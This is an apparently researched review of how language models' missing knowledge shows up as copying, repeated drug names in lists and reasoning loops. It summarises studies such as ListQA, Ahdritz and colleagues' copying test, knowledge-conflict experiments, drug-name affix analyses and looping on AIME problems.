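Newer models still have large gaps in their knowledge of lists. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models 9,045 questions, each with 3 to 10 correct answers. The score combined how many of the right answers a model gave with how many of its answers were right. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%. Giving nine of the models the relevant Wikipedia page raised their scores by 34 to 65 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, for example, went from 16.0% to 80.5%.

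The main ListQA scores don't separate repeats from other wrong answers, so they can't show how often these models repeat themselves when they lack facts. But researchers could use the same questions to make a comparison missing from the original experiment: how often models repeat themselves with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt and with an irrelevant one. Impossible requests couldn't explain a difference between the two, because the questions ask only for answers that exist.

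## Using copying as a test of what a model does not know

If a model copies more readily when it lacks a fact, its readiness to copy could reveal which facts it lacks. Ahdritz and colleagues based their In-Context Learning Test on this idea. The test puts a possible answer in the context and measures whether the model adopts it. It is meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which entropy alone cannot do.

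### How the test works

1. Give the model a prompt and note its most probable next tokens.
2. For each of these candidates, build a new text. It consists of the prompt followed by the candidate, and then the prompt again, with a marker for the start of a new document before each copy of the prompt.
3. Feed each new text to the same model and calculate the entropy of its next-token probabilities.
4. Keep the lowest of these entropies. A low value suggests missing knowledge, and a high value suggests that several continuations are acceptable.

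Suppose a small model must continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" and gives Sweden, Finland, Norway and Russia a probability of 0.25 each, so its entropy is 2 bits. After a document that names Finland, it gives Finland 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, and the entropy falls to about 0.4 bits. With the prompt "Vänern is", four continuations might also start at 0.25 each. But after a document that continues this phrase with "a", the model might give "a" only 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, so the entropy falls only to about 1.9 bits.

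The marker makes the hint look like a separate document. If more training could have taught the model the missing fact, the model would have learned it from other documents, and the hint imitates one of them. Another article about Vänern would name the same country, but it could easily follow "Vänern is" with different words.

The lowest entropy shows whether the model copies at least one candidate, but not whether that candidate is correct. In the example, the model adopts Finland, and the test correctly indicates that the model didn't know the answer.

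### A model that learned when to copy

Ahdritz and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions to check that such a model can learn to copy selectively at all. Each question was a string of bits with a one-bit answer, and the first bit of the string marked the question's type. For one type, each question had a randomly chosen answer that stayed fixed, so the model could in principle memorise it. For the other type, they drew a new random answer every time the question appeared. In some training prompts, the target question also appeared earlier with an answer, which the model could copy.

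In the published examples, the model initially gave both possible answers about the same probability, whatever the type of question. The researchers then added a copy of the question with an answer. The model moved towards the supplied answer, right or wrong, when the question was of the fixed type, but its prediction didn't change when the question was of the random type.

Training had rewarded this behaviour, because copying the earlier answer always worked for repeated questions of the fixed type and never helped for the random type. The opening bit also marked which questions had a fixed answer, a label that ordinary text lacks, but it did not mark which answers the model did not know. The experiment therefore shows that a model can copy selectively, but not that it stops copying once it has learned the answer.

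### Results on real text

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the two kinds of uncertainty, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model to approximate the labels. They took Wikipedia articles written after the LLaMA models' training data ended and selected tokens on which a small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. If the larger model was nearly certain on the same token, with an entropy of about 0.2 bits or less, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they counted it as aleatoric. They left out the cases in between and repeated the procedure for tokens on which the small model had an entropy of 3 to 4 bits.

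They scored the test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it correctly identifies which is which when given one random epistemic token and one random aleatoric token. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

| Small model | Larger model | Small model's entropy | AUC of the copying test | AUC of the small model's entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.71 | 0.56 |
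| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 2–3 bits | 0.54 | 0.54 |

LLaMA 7B tends to copy more readily when it lacks knowledge, but the test gets about three pairs in ten wrong. The test did worse with LLaMA 30B, so there is little reason to expect it to improve with model size.

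The test performed close to chance on Pythia because Pythia tends to repeat the earlier text verbatim whatever the prompt, so its entropy falls in both cases. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this is partly because Pythia has only an end-of-document marker, while LLaMA has separate markers for the start and end. Much of the research on repetition, including *From Loops to Oops* and the comparison of natural and induced loops, relies on Pythia, whose tendency to copy is poor evidence that it lacks knowledge.

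The markers also mattered a great deal for LLaMA. In a separate series of tests with the 7B and 30B models, the AUC was 0.68 with the usual marker and 0.56 without one. When a model repeats a drug in a list, there is no marker between the earlier mention and the current line, so the test works worst under the conditions most like ordinary repetition.

Changing the hint had less effect. When random tokens replaced the model's own candidates, the AUC was still 0.61, so the model's tendency to copy even an unlikely word gives some information about what it does not know.

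Some of the test's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Ahdritz and colleagues say that the test often fails where the larger model also lacks knowledge. If neither model has stored the population of a village in Yemen, the case is labeled aleatoric because the larger model is uncertain, even though only one figure is correct.

A further problem is that a list of drugs can involve both kinds of uncertainty at once. Several drugs may be acceptable as the next entry, and the model may have stored only some of them. The study ignores such mixtures. Its researchers tried to write prompts with known labels, such as "Stockholm is located in" (one right answer) and "Sweden is home to" (many), but couldn't produce a varied enough set.

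### Reading the uncertainty from inside the model

Ahdritz and colleagues had much more success with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations and predict something about the model or the text. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Their probe had to predict from the small model's activations whether the larger model would be nearly certain.

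On Wikipedia text, linear probes reached an AUC of 0.94 for LLaMA 7B and 30B, and 0.93 for 7B and 65B. To rule out easy cues, the researchers made sure that the tokens just before the target were equally common in both groups. Without retraining, the probe for LLaMA 7B and 30B reached 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer forums.

A linear probe scored 0.87 on Pythia 1.4B, although the copying test had failed on models from the same family. Pythia's activations therefore contain information about its uncertainty that can't be seen in its copying. A model that copies in every case may still have different activations for facts it has stored and facts it hasn't.

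The high scores depend partly on leaving out borderline cases. With those included, linear probes for LLaMA 7B and 65B scored between 0.80 and 0.83. Ordinary text is harder still because epistemic cases are rare in it. On such text, a non-linear probe trained to estimate the larger model's entropy found only 14% of the tokens on which that entropy was below 1 bit, though it was right about 70% of the tokens it flagged.

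Later methods use extra questions instead of probes. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, add auxiliary questions to a prompt and use the model's predictions to calculate an upper limit on its aleatoric uncertainty, which gives a lower limit on the epistemic part. But the epistemic uncertainty they measure comes from having too few examples in the prompt, not from facts missing from the weights. Errors in the context can also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), randomly changing the answers in a prompt's examples raised the estimates of both.

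### When the context contradicts a stored fact

Copying a wrong answer can show that a model lacks the right one only if models that have stored the right answer tend not to copy the wrong one. Researchers have tested this by giving models statements that contradict facts they had learned.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained a model called T5 to answer questions from passages and then changed the answers in the passages. For example, one passage now said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated the memorisation ratio

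$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model still gave the original answer and $p_s$ is the share in which it gave the substitute. The ratio was 29.5% for questions from the training set and 1.5% for new questions whose answers did not occur in that set. The model thus followed the passage more often when it had not learned the answer in this training, as the copying test assumes. (It may have learned some of those answers in its earlier, general training.)

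But even on the training questions, the model chose the substitute more than twice as often as the original. Its choice also depended on how much it had been trained to rely on passages. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the original's share of these choices on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

The model's confidence was little help in identifying false answers on new questions. When the model copied a substitute answer, it was less confident than with the original passage in only 52% of cases, which is close to chance.

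In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of them. The researchers meant to include only facts that GPT-2 completed correctly without the false sentence. But in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that, without that sentence, the true answer was GPT-2's top choice for only 5,179 of the prompts.

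Dotsinski and colleagues built a new set using only facts that GPT-2 completed correctly. GPT-2 still favored the false answer 95% of the time. They then replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", again keeping only cases that GPT-2 answered correctly on its own. With the question, it favored the false answer only about half the time. Since GPT-2 had the facts in both tests, most of the copying in the original prompts must have come from the repeated sentence, not a lack of knowledge.

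Ortu and colleagues also intervened inside GPT-2 Small, multiplying two copy-suppressing heads' attention to the false answer by five. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50% without adding any facts to the model. A model may therefore copy because its suppression is weak, even when it has stored the right answer.

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) compared the entropy at the answer with and without a retrieved passage. Passages that supported the model's stored knowledge lowered the entropy sharply, while contradictory passages tended to raise it, though more clearly in some tests than in others. The copying test could therefore also measure how a false hint changes the entropy. If the entropy falls, the model probably has no strong answer of its own; if it rises, a stored answer may be competing with the hint.

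This variation could still fail when the false text is persuasive. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that models almost always give the context's answer when a coherent passage supports it. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) reports that misleading context often made three models' answers consistently wrong. However, in *Task Matters* (2025), models did worse on tasks that required knowledge when the required answer contradicted their stored knowledge, and they relied more on that knowledge when the passage was implausible.

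### Do models copy more about rare subjects?

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the largest recent test of rare subjects. They told 31 models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. The main test covered 218 countries and more than 47,000 false pairings.

In 17 of the 31 models, the true capital won clearly more often for countries that are common in written text. This fits the idea that models copy more when their knowledge is weak. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned even the rare capitals well from their enormous training data. Another possible reason is that both models almost always copied with this prompt, which left little room for a difference between common and rare countries.

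The wording of the question mattered much more than the country. Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0% of cases with the standard question, but in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". It had stored nearly all the capitals but still copied when given the standard question. Someone who used only that question might have concluded that the model knew none of them.

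Fouilhé and colleagues avoid this mistake by also asking for the fact without the false statement, as a control. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they copied a false author, they had no stored answer to override. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named at least 85% of the capitals correctly, so they copied false capitals despite stored knowledge.

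When the false statement appeared twice before the question, Pythia models of every size preferred the false capital even more often, in 85% to 97% of cases. Similarly, if a model names the same invented drug twice in its own answer, the second mention might strengthen the effect of the first, even if the model has stored a better candidate.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, show that a model can still hold a fact while it copies a false one. They tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only questions that the models could answer without help. The researchers instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there. After a sentence such as "According to records, Elkhorn Ridge is located in Dublin", the models almost never gave the true answer. The researchers then added a fixed vector to the activations at the false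 answer. When they did this at the best layer, the models gave the true answer in about a quarter to three quarters of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

Farahani and colleagues multiplied the vector by 3 to make the models copy and by 30 to make them recall. Such interventions show that researchers can control whether a model uses context or memory, but *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that they do not show whether an unedited model uses the same internal signals to choose.

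None of these studies changed how much a model knew while keeping the rest of its training the same. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues came close in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) by replacing most names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The resulting models recalled almost no facts about named people or places. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt, a 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 44.9 on a set of real search questions, compared with 35.7 for an ordinary model of the same size and training.

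Removing knowledge therefore made the model better at using the context without making it copy indiscriminately. It declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. An important limitation of the comparison is that the prompts also contained placeholders instead of names. When an ordinary model is asked about a rare drug, the prompt still includes the drug's name, and its spelling or resemblance to other drug names may suggest an answer.

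## Drug names and how little a model may know behind them

Many drug names indicate the type of drug. Names ending in -cillin, for example, belong to penicillin antibiotics, and the World Health Organization standardises many such endings. A model can therefore write something plausible about a drug from the ending of its name alone. If a model lists one drug three times with a sensible remark beside each entry, the remarks don't show that it knows more than the drug's type.

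Researchers have measured how little some models know about individual drugs. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes them repeat drug names.

### Taking a drug name apart

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested which part of a drug's name a model relies on. They took 653 drugs from an American Medical Association list of affixes, the standard word parts in drug names, and replaced the stem, the affix or both with invented strings. For example, "ampicillin" becomes "dimicillin" with a new stem, and "dimiglimto" with a new stem and affix. They made ten sets of variants for each drug.

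Mo and colleagues asked the models two types of question. The first was multiple choice, "What is ampicillin?", with four options: the right definition, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". They recorded the probability of the definition that fits the original drug. The second was an open question about whether the drug was effective and appropriate for treating a particular condition. They recorded the probability of "Yes" as a sign that the model treats the name as a real drug.

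In their notation, the first letter stands for the stem and the second for the affix, with R for real and N for invented. The total signal is the average difference between the real name and a completely invented one:

$$\text{TotalSignal} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i, \qquad t_i = p_{RR}^{(i)} - p_{NN}^{(i)}$$

Here $n$ is 10, the number of variants, and $t_i$ is the difference for variant $i$. The affix score is the share of that difference that remains when only the affix is real:

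$$\text{AffixScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i}{t_i}, \qquad a_i = p_{NR}^{(i)} - p_{NN}^{(i)}$$

A stem score works the same way with $p_{RN}$. Subtracting these two shares from the total leaves the holistic score, the part of the response that requires the complete name.

These constructed probabilities show three possible results, assuming for simplicity that all ten variants give the same numbers.

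| Drug | Real name | Real ending only | Real stem only | Both invented | Total signal | Affix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised by its ending | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Recognised as a whole | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Not recognised | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.03 | (not used) |

For the drug recognised by its ending, the affix score is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 0.71. The model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 in both top rows, so we can't tell from its answer about the real drug which kind of recognition produced it.

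### What two small models knew

Mo and colleagues applied this method to OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They labeled a drug "no signal" if its total signal, minus the standard deviation across the ten variants, was 0.1 or less. They classified the other drugs by their highest score, or as mixed if the top two scores were close.

| Main source of the response | OLMo, multiple choice | OLMo, open question | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, open question |
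|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable signal | 384 (59%) | 334 (51%) | 250 (38%) | 258 (40%) |
| The affix | 120 (18%) | 80 (12%) | 206 (32%) | 110 (17%) |
| The whole name | 115 (18%) | 172 (26%) | 157 (24%) | 187 (29%) |
| The stem, or mixed | 34 (5%) | 67 (10%) | 40 (6%) | 98 (15%) |

OLMo therefore showed no reliable sign of drug-specific knowledge for more than half of the drugs. Qwen recognised more of them, but much of its advantage in multiple choice came from affixes in the drugs' names.

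The multiple-choice figures are more convincing than those from the open question. For the 384 drugs without a signal, OLMo ranked the right definition first only 24% of the time, about chance with four options. In the open question, a model that answers "Yes" to every name will show no signal even for drugs it knows. Meditron3, a version of Qwen with extra medical training, had no signal for 474 drugs in that test, largely because it also answered "Yes" to invented names.

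The threshold also puts some doubtful cases in the "no signal" group. A drug with an average signal of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would count as having no signal, although the model may know something about it.

OLMo did almost as well on multiple-choice questions without drug-specific knowledge. It ranked the right definition first 87% of the time for drugs it recognised by their affix and 88% of the time for drugs it recognised as a whole. The difference was clearer when it had to give details. When asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo described the targets, trials and results of other drugs ending in -ciclib.

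Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either. For 41 of 70 invented names with real affixes, Qwen chose the definition that the affix implied, but it mentioned the affix in only 8 of its explanations.

Knowing only a drug's class could plausibly lead a model to repeat names. Palbociclib, ribociclib and abemaciclib begin differently, and a model writes the beginning first. Knowing that -ciclib drugs treat breast cancer doesn't help it choose among these beginnings. If their logits are nearly equal, a small boost from copying could make the model repeat a name already on the list. Mo and colleagues did not test this, since each of their prompts asked about a single name.

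### Rare drugs

Because OLMo's training text is public, Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appears in it. Of the 653 names, 37 never appeared and 28 appeared at least a million times. They compared these counts with the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

In multiple choice, OLMo relied somewhat more on the affix for rare drugs and on the whole name for common ones. The correlation was −0.21 for the affix score and 0.17 for the holistic score. In the open question, the holistic score had a similar correlation of 0.19, but the affix score's was only −0.06, which was not statistically significant. The link between rarity and affixes is therefore weak and holds only for multiple choice, although *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), an article from Ai2, the institute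 that develops OLMo, presents it as a general result.

These correlations also leave out all the drugs without a reliable signal, so they can't show whether OLMo failed to recognise those drugs because they were rare.

### Pokémon in the medicine list

Models also accept invented medicines as real. Mo and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on invented drug names with real affixes. In multiple choice, larger models were more likely than 7-billion-parameter ones to choose the definition the affix implied. Some models even treated "tablecillin" as a medicine. In a sample of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 79% contained information about a real one.

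In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues' summary, models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Pokémon names were not designed to follow drug-naming rules, so the surrounding list probably did more than their endings to make them believable.

In an earlier experiment at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, researchers inserted false diseases, laboratory values and clinical signs into case descriptions. Medical Economics (2025) reported that six models elaborated on the false details in up to 83% of cases when the prompt contained no warning. Warnings reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

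Accepting a false name doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, because it may go along with a request it could have recognised as wrong. *When helpfulness backfires* reports that models do not reliably resist illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to spot the flaw.

Larger commercial models also have gaps in their knowledge of drugs. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other models on Indian outpatient prescriptions. Most of their fabrications about medicines concerned the generic name, which the models had to infer because it was not printed on the sheet. They invented an active ingredient for a real entry more often than they invented a whole drug.

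These studies test whether models lack knowledge or fail to question false information. They don't measure repetition, so they can't show that a model repeats a drug's name because it knows little about the drug.

### Has anyone counted repeated drugs?

No published study seems to count how often models repeat a drug name in a list or clinical note when they should name a new drug, though several studies measure something similar.

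*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested how well seven open models turned hospital notes into structured data. In 221 cases, a program could not find a complete data structure in the output, and endless repetition caused 218 of these failures. They were more common with prompts that asked only for medications, symptoms or demographic details than with prompts that asked for everything. The narrower prompts may have left the models with fewer items to list, but the researchers did not test this explanation or count how many loops consisted of drug names. Because the information was in the notes and all the models used greedy decoding, these loops are weak evidence that the models lacked medical knowledge.

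*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* found more repeated word pairs and less varied vocabulary in model-written notes than in physicians' notes. It measured wording in general, not drug names.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counts how many answers name each psychiatric drug. The antidepressant sertraline appeared in 5,974 answers, but an answer that named it ten times would count only once. Repetition across answers can also come from a preference for familiar brands. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models favoured such brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient.

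The sertraline figures do show that repeats are harder to count when a drug has two names. In 1,370 of those answers, the model used both "sertraline" and the brand name Zoloft. A program that looks for identical names would miss a list that included the drug once under each name. A program that treats the two names as the same drug would catch that repeat, but it would also have to ignore harmless cases such as "sertraline (Zoloft)".

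### When a clinical text should repeat a name

A hospital letter may need to name the same drug in the patient's history, the current prescriptions and the treatment plan. Varying the name for style would be dangerous, because a reader who sees paracetamol in one paragraph and acetaminophen in the next might think the patient takes two drugs.

Even a correct list can contain the same drug more than once. A patient coming off a steroid may have one line for each step down in dose. Pharmacy records contain a new entry for every refill, and *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) notes that long-term heart drugs have many entries. When models extracted each patient's current drugs from such records, these heart drugs were among those most often left out. These drugs were also among the most common in the records, so there were more chances to miss them.

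Real medical records contain a lot of copied text. The AMA reports on a study of more than 104 million notes from one American health system, which found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Li and colleagues found that models trained on other repetitive text learned to repeat more, so a model trained on such notes probably would too.

Discouraging repetition can therefore remove correct drugs, as in the earlier example of a penalty that favoured the wrong name. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, observed a similar problem in a phone app that used a 270-million-parameter Gemma model to read prescriptions. The app applied a repetition penalty to stop the model from copying its instructions. In a test on photographs of only 15 made-up prescriptions, switching the penalty off raised the share of medicines the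 app found from 8% to 17%. Jayaraman hypothesises that the penalty counted drug names in the prompt as already used, which would penalise the names the model had to copy.

However, the penalty was meant to solve a real problem. The model sometimes listed "ZolvaX", an example drug from its instructions, as if it were on the prescription.

### Four checks on a repeated name

Once we know an entry should have been new, four checks can help explain the repeat. They are a proposal based on methods from the experiments above, not an established test. Suppose a model lists eight treatments for a disease and names drug A in entries 1 and 5.

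Testing starts with the first repeat, because self-reinforcement may inflate the probability of later ones. One cuts the text off just before the name in entry 5 and records the probability of drug A's first token. If another candidate begins with the same token, the comparison has to include the token where the names diverge. If the probability is 0.2 and several other names are almost as likely, the model may lack the relevant knowledge or may have learned several good treatments. A probability of 0.8 could come from the earlier mention of drug A or from the model's weights.

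One can separate these by replacing drug A in entry 1 with another real treatment and measuring again. Replacing the entry is better than deleting it, which would also change the list's length and numbering. Any mention of drug A's brand name must also be removed. It is best to try several replacements, since one of them might be the drug the model would otherwise have named in entry 5. Replacing a different entry serves as a control, because any edit may shift the probabilities a little.

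The result is easy to misread because removing the earlier mention makes drug A a correct new answer instead of a repeat. In the lists that Yan and Jia studied, models lowered the logits of answers they had already given, so removing the mention may make drug A more likely. These made-up probabilities for entry 5 show three possible outcomes.

| Drug A with the earlier mention | Drug A without it | Best unused treatment without it | Likely explanation |
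|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Copying overrode a treatment that the model had stored |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Copying filled a gap in the model's knowledge |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | The model has stored drug A and little else for this disease |

Drug A's probability can fall steeply whether or not the model knows another treatment, and the probability of the best unused treatment helps distinguish these cases. If drug A becomes more likely, the earlier mention was making it less likely, but no other candidate was likely enough to replace it. This suggests missing knowledge only if the disease has more treatments to name, since a model may also repeat itself because a list is complete.

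To see what else the model could have written, we can change the decoding rule: restore the original text, cut it off before entry 5 again, and sample 50 continuations at temperature 1 without a repetition penalty. Suppose drug A has a probability of 0.4 and six unused names have 0.1 each. Greedy decoding repeats drug A every time, while sampling picks one of the other names about 60% of the time. The repeat was a decoding artefact only if those names are suitable drugs. Someone has to look them up, because an invented name with a real drug-name ending can be convincing. If sampling mostly repeats the drugs in entries 2 to 4 instead, the problem isn't specific to drug A.

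Chatbot users usually can't see probabilities, but they can approximate this check by requesting the same list many times. The first four entries will also vary, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The last check compares common, rare and invented drugs, using many lists in the same format. A prompt might ask for five medicines of the same class as a named drug, provided that at least five exist. The drugs could be chosen using *When helpfulness backfires*, which ranked 550 of them by how often their generic names appear in large collections of training text. Rarity is only a rough guide to what a model knows, so it would also help to ask the model about each drug separately or use the method of Mo and colleagues. The names should have similar numbers of tokens, because a longer name has more tokens that the model can fill in by copying.

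If the model repeats itself equally often for common, rare and invented drugs, missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. More repeats for rare drugs than for common ones would suggest that missing knowledge contributes. The invented drugs should include names with real endings, such as dimicillin, and names without them, such as dimiglimto. If only the names without real endings lead to many repeats, knowing a drug's class may be enough to continue a list without repeating much. When the model answers that a drug doesn't exist, it has avoided repetition in the right way, so those answers need a separate count.

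If models repeated a drug in 10% of lists about common drugs and 20% of lists about rare ones, researchers would need about 200 lists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

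## Reasoning models that circle on hard problems

A mathematics problem usually states every fact a model needs, but the model may not know the next step. Loops on such problems became common with reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. This working, called a chain of thought, can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Some developers train these models by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. Others use distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate chains written by a larger one (the teacher).

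Someone working through a problem well often goes back to restate the question, check a result, or drop an approach and start again. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues suggest that severe loops returned with reasoning models because these models are trained on texts that contain many such backward steps. A model gets stuck in a loop if it keeps repeating the same one.

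### Competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

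| Model | Answers that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (the teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |

The strict definition greatly lowers the measured rate. If a 10-token run had to appear only 10 times to count, QwQ-32B's rate would be 49%. But nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model had to use repeatedly in its working.

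The most informative result is that OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher, so OpenThinker3's probabilities must contain errors that QwQ-32B's don't.

Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked each model's problems by its accuracy at temperature 0.8, where loops are much rarer, and compared the hardest and easiest thirds at temperature 0. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. This fits the idea that a lack of ability causes loops, but hard problems also take longer to work through, which gives a loop more chances to start.

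The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached their output limit. A loop that starts after the model has solved the problem can't come from a missing step in the mathematics.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) found a similarly sharp divide in a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On hard problems, its answers either ended within 2,000 tokens and were right 88% of the time, or ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens and were right 0.6% of the time. Scrambling a problem's text can also lead to long, unsuccessful answers. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), models had to unscramble each problem before solving it. On one kind of scrambling, a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got no answers right. The difficulty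 may have been in reading the problems rather than in the mathematics.

### What the models could have written instead

Pipis and colleagues examined two of OpenThinker3 1.5B's answers in detail to find out whether a looping model had anything better to write. In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random, and each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating in different forms that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order.

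The other problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made an error that implied the last digit was 0, identified the contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. Later it needed sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets, but then kept repeating one line of checks and never moved on.

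The researchers cut the text at three points and sampled 50 continuations from each model. GPT-5 judged how many made real progress.

| Where they cut the text | Student, temperature 0.7 | Teacher, temperature 0.7 | Student, temperature 1 | Teacher, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters problem, before the final loop | 1 | 34 | 8 | 32 |
| Digits problem, at the first contradiction | 19 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
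| Digits problem, at the final loop | 10 | 34 | 27 | 42 |

In the letters problem, changing the decoding rule hardly helped the student. It almost never wrote a useful next step, so the loop was mainly a sign that it couldn't find one. In the final loop of the digits problem, the student made progress in more than half of its continuations at temperature 1, so it could often take the next step, but greedy decoding kept it looping.

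With greedy decoding, the teacher also got stuck at that last point in all five attempts, although it had escaped easily from the earlier ones. By then the text contained several rounds of the student's confused working, which may have led the stronger model into the same loop. These two problems are only illustrations, but they show that one answer can contain loops with different causes.

### How uncertainty about the next step becomes a loop

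Pipis and colleagues explain the first kind of loop with a short proof (Proposition 3.1). Suppose the training text contains $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step. In the text, the right step comes next with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, the next step is instead an easy one that is the same in every situation, such as going back to the beginning.

Now suppose the model can't tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for going back and $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ for the other steps. Standard training minimises the average of $-\log q$ over the steps actually taken, which is

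$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. Under that condition, the loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to the number in front of its logarithm:

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu \quad \text{for every } i.$$

So $q_0 = p/\mu$ and $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. Adding them all up gives $1/\mu = 1$, hence $\mu = 1$ and

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

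The model learns exactly how often the text goes back, but it divides the probability of the right step among $n$ candidates. With $p = 0.3$:

| Steps the model can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of going back | Choice under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The right step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two steps |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Going back |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Going back |
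| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Going back |

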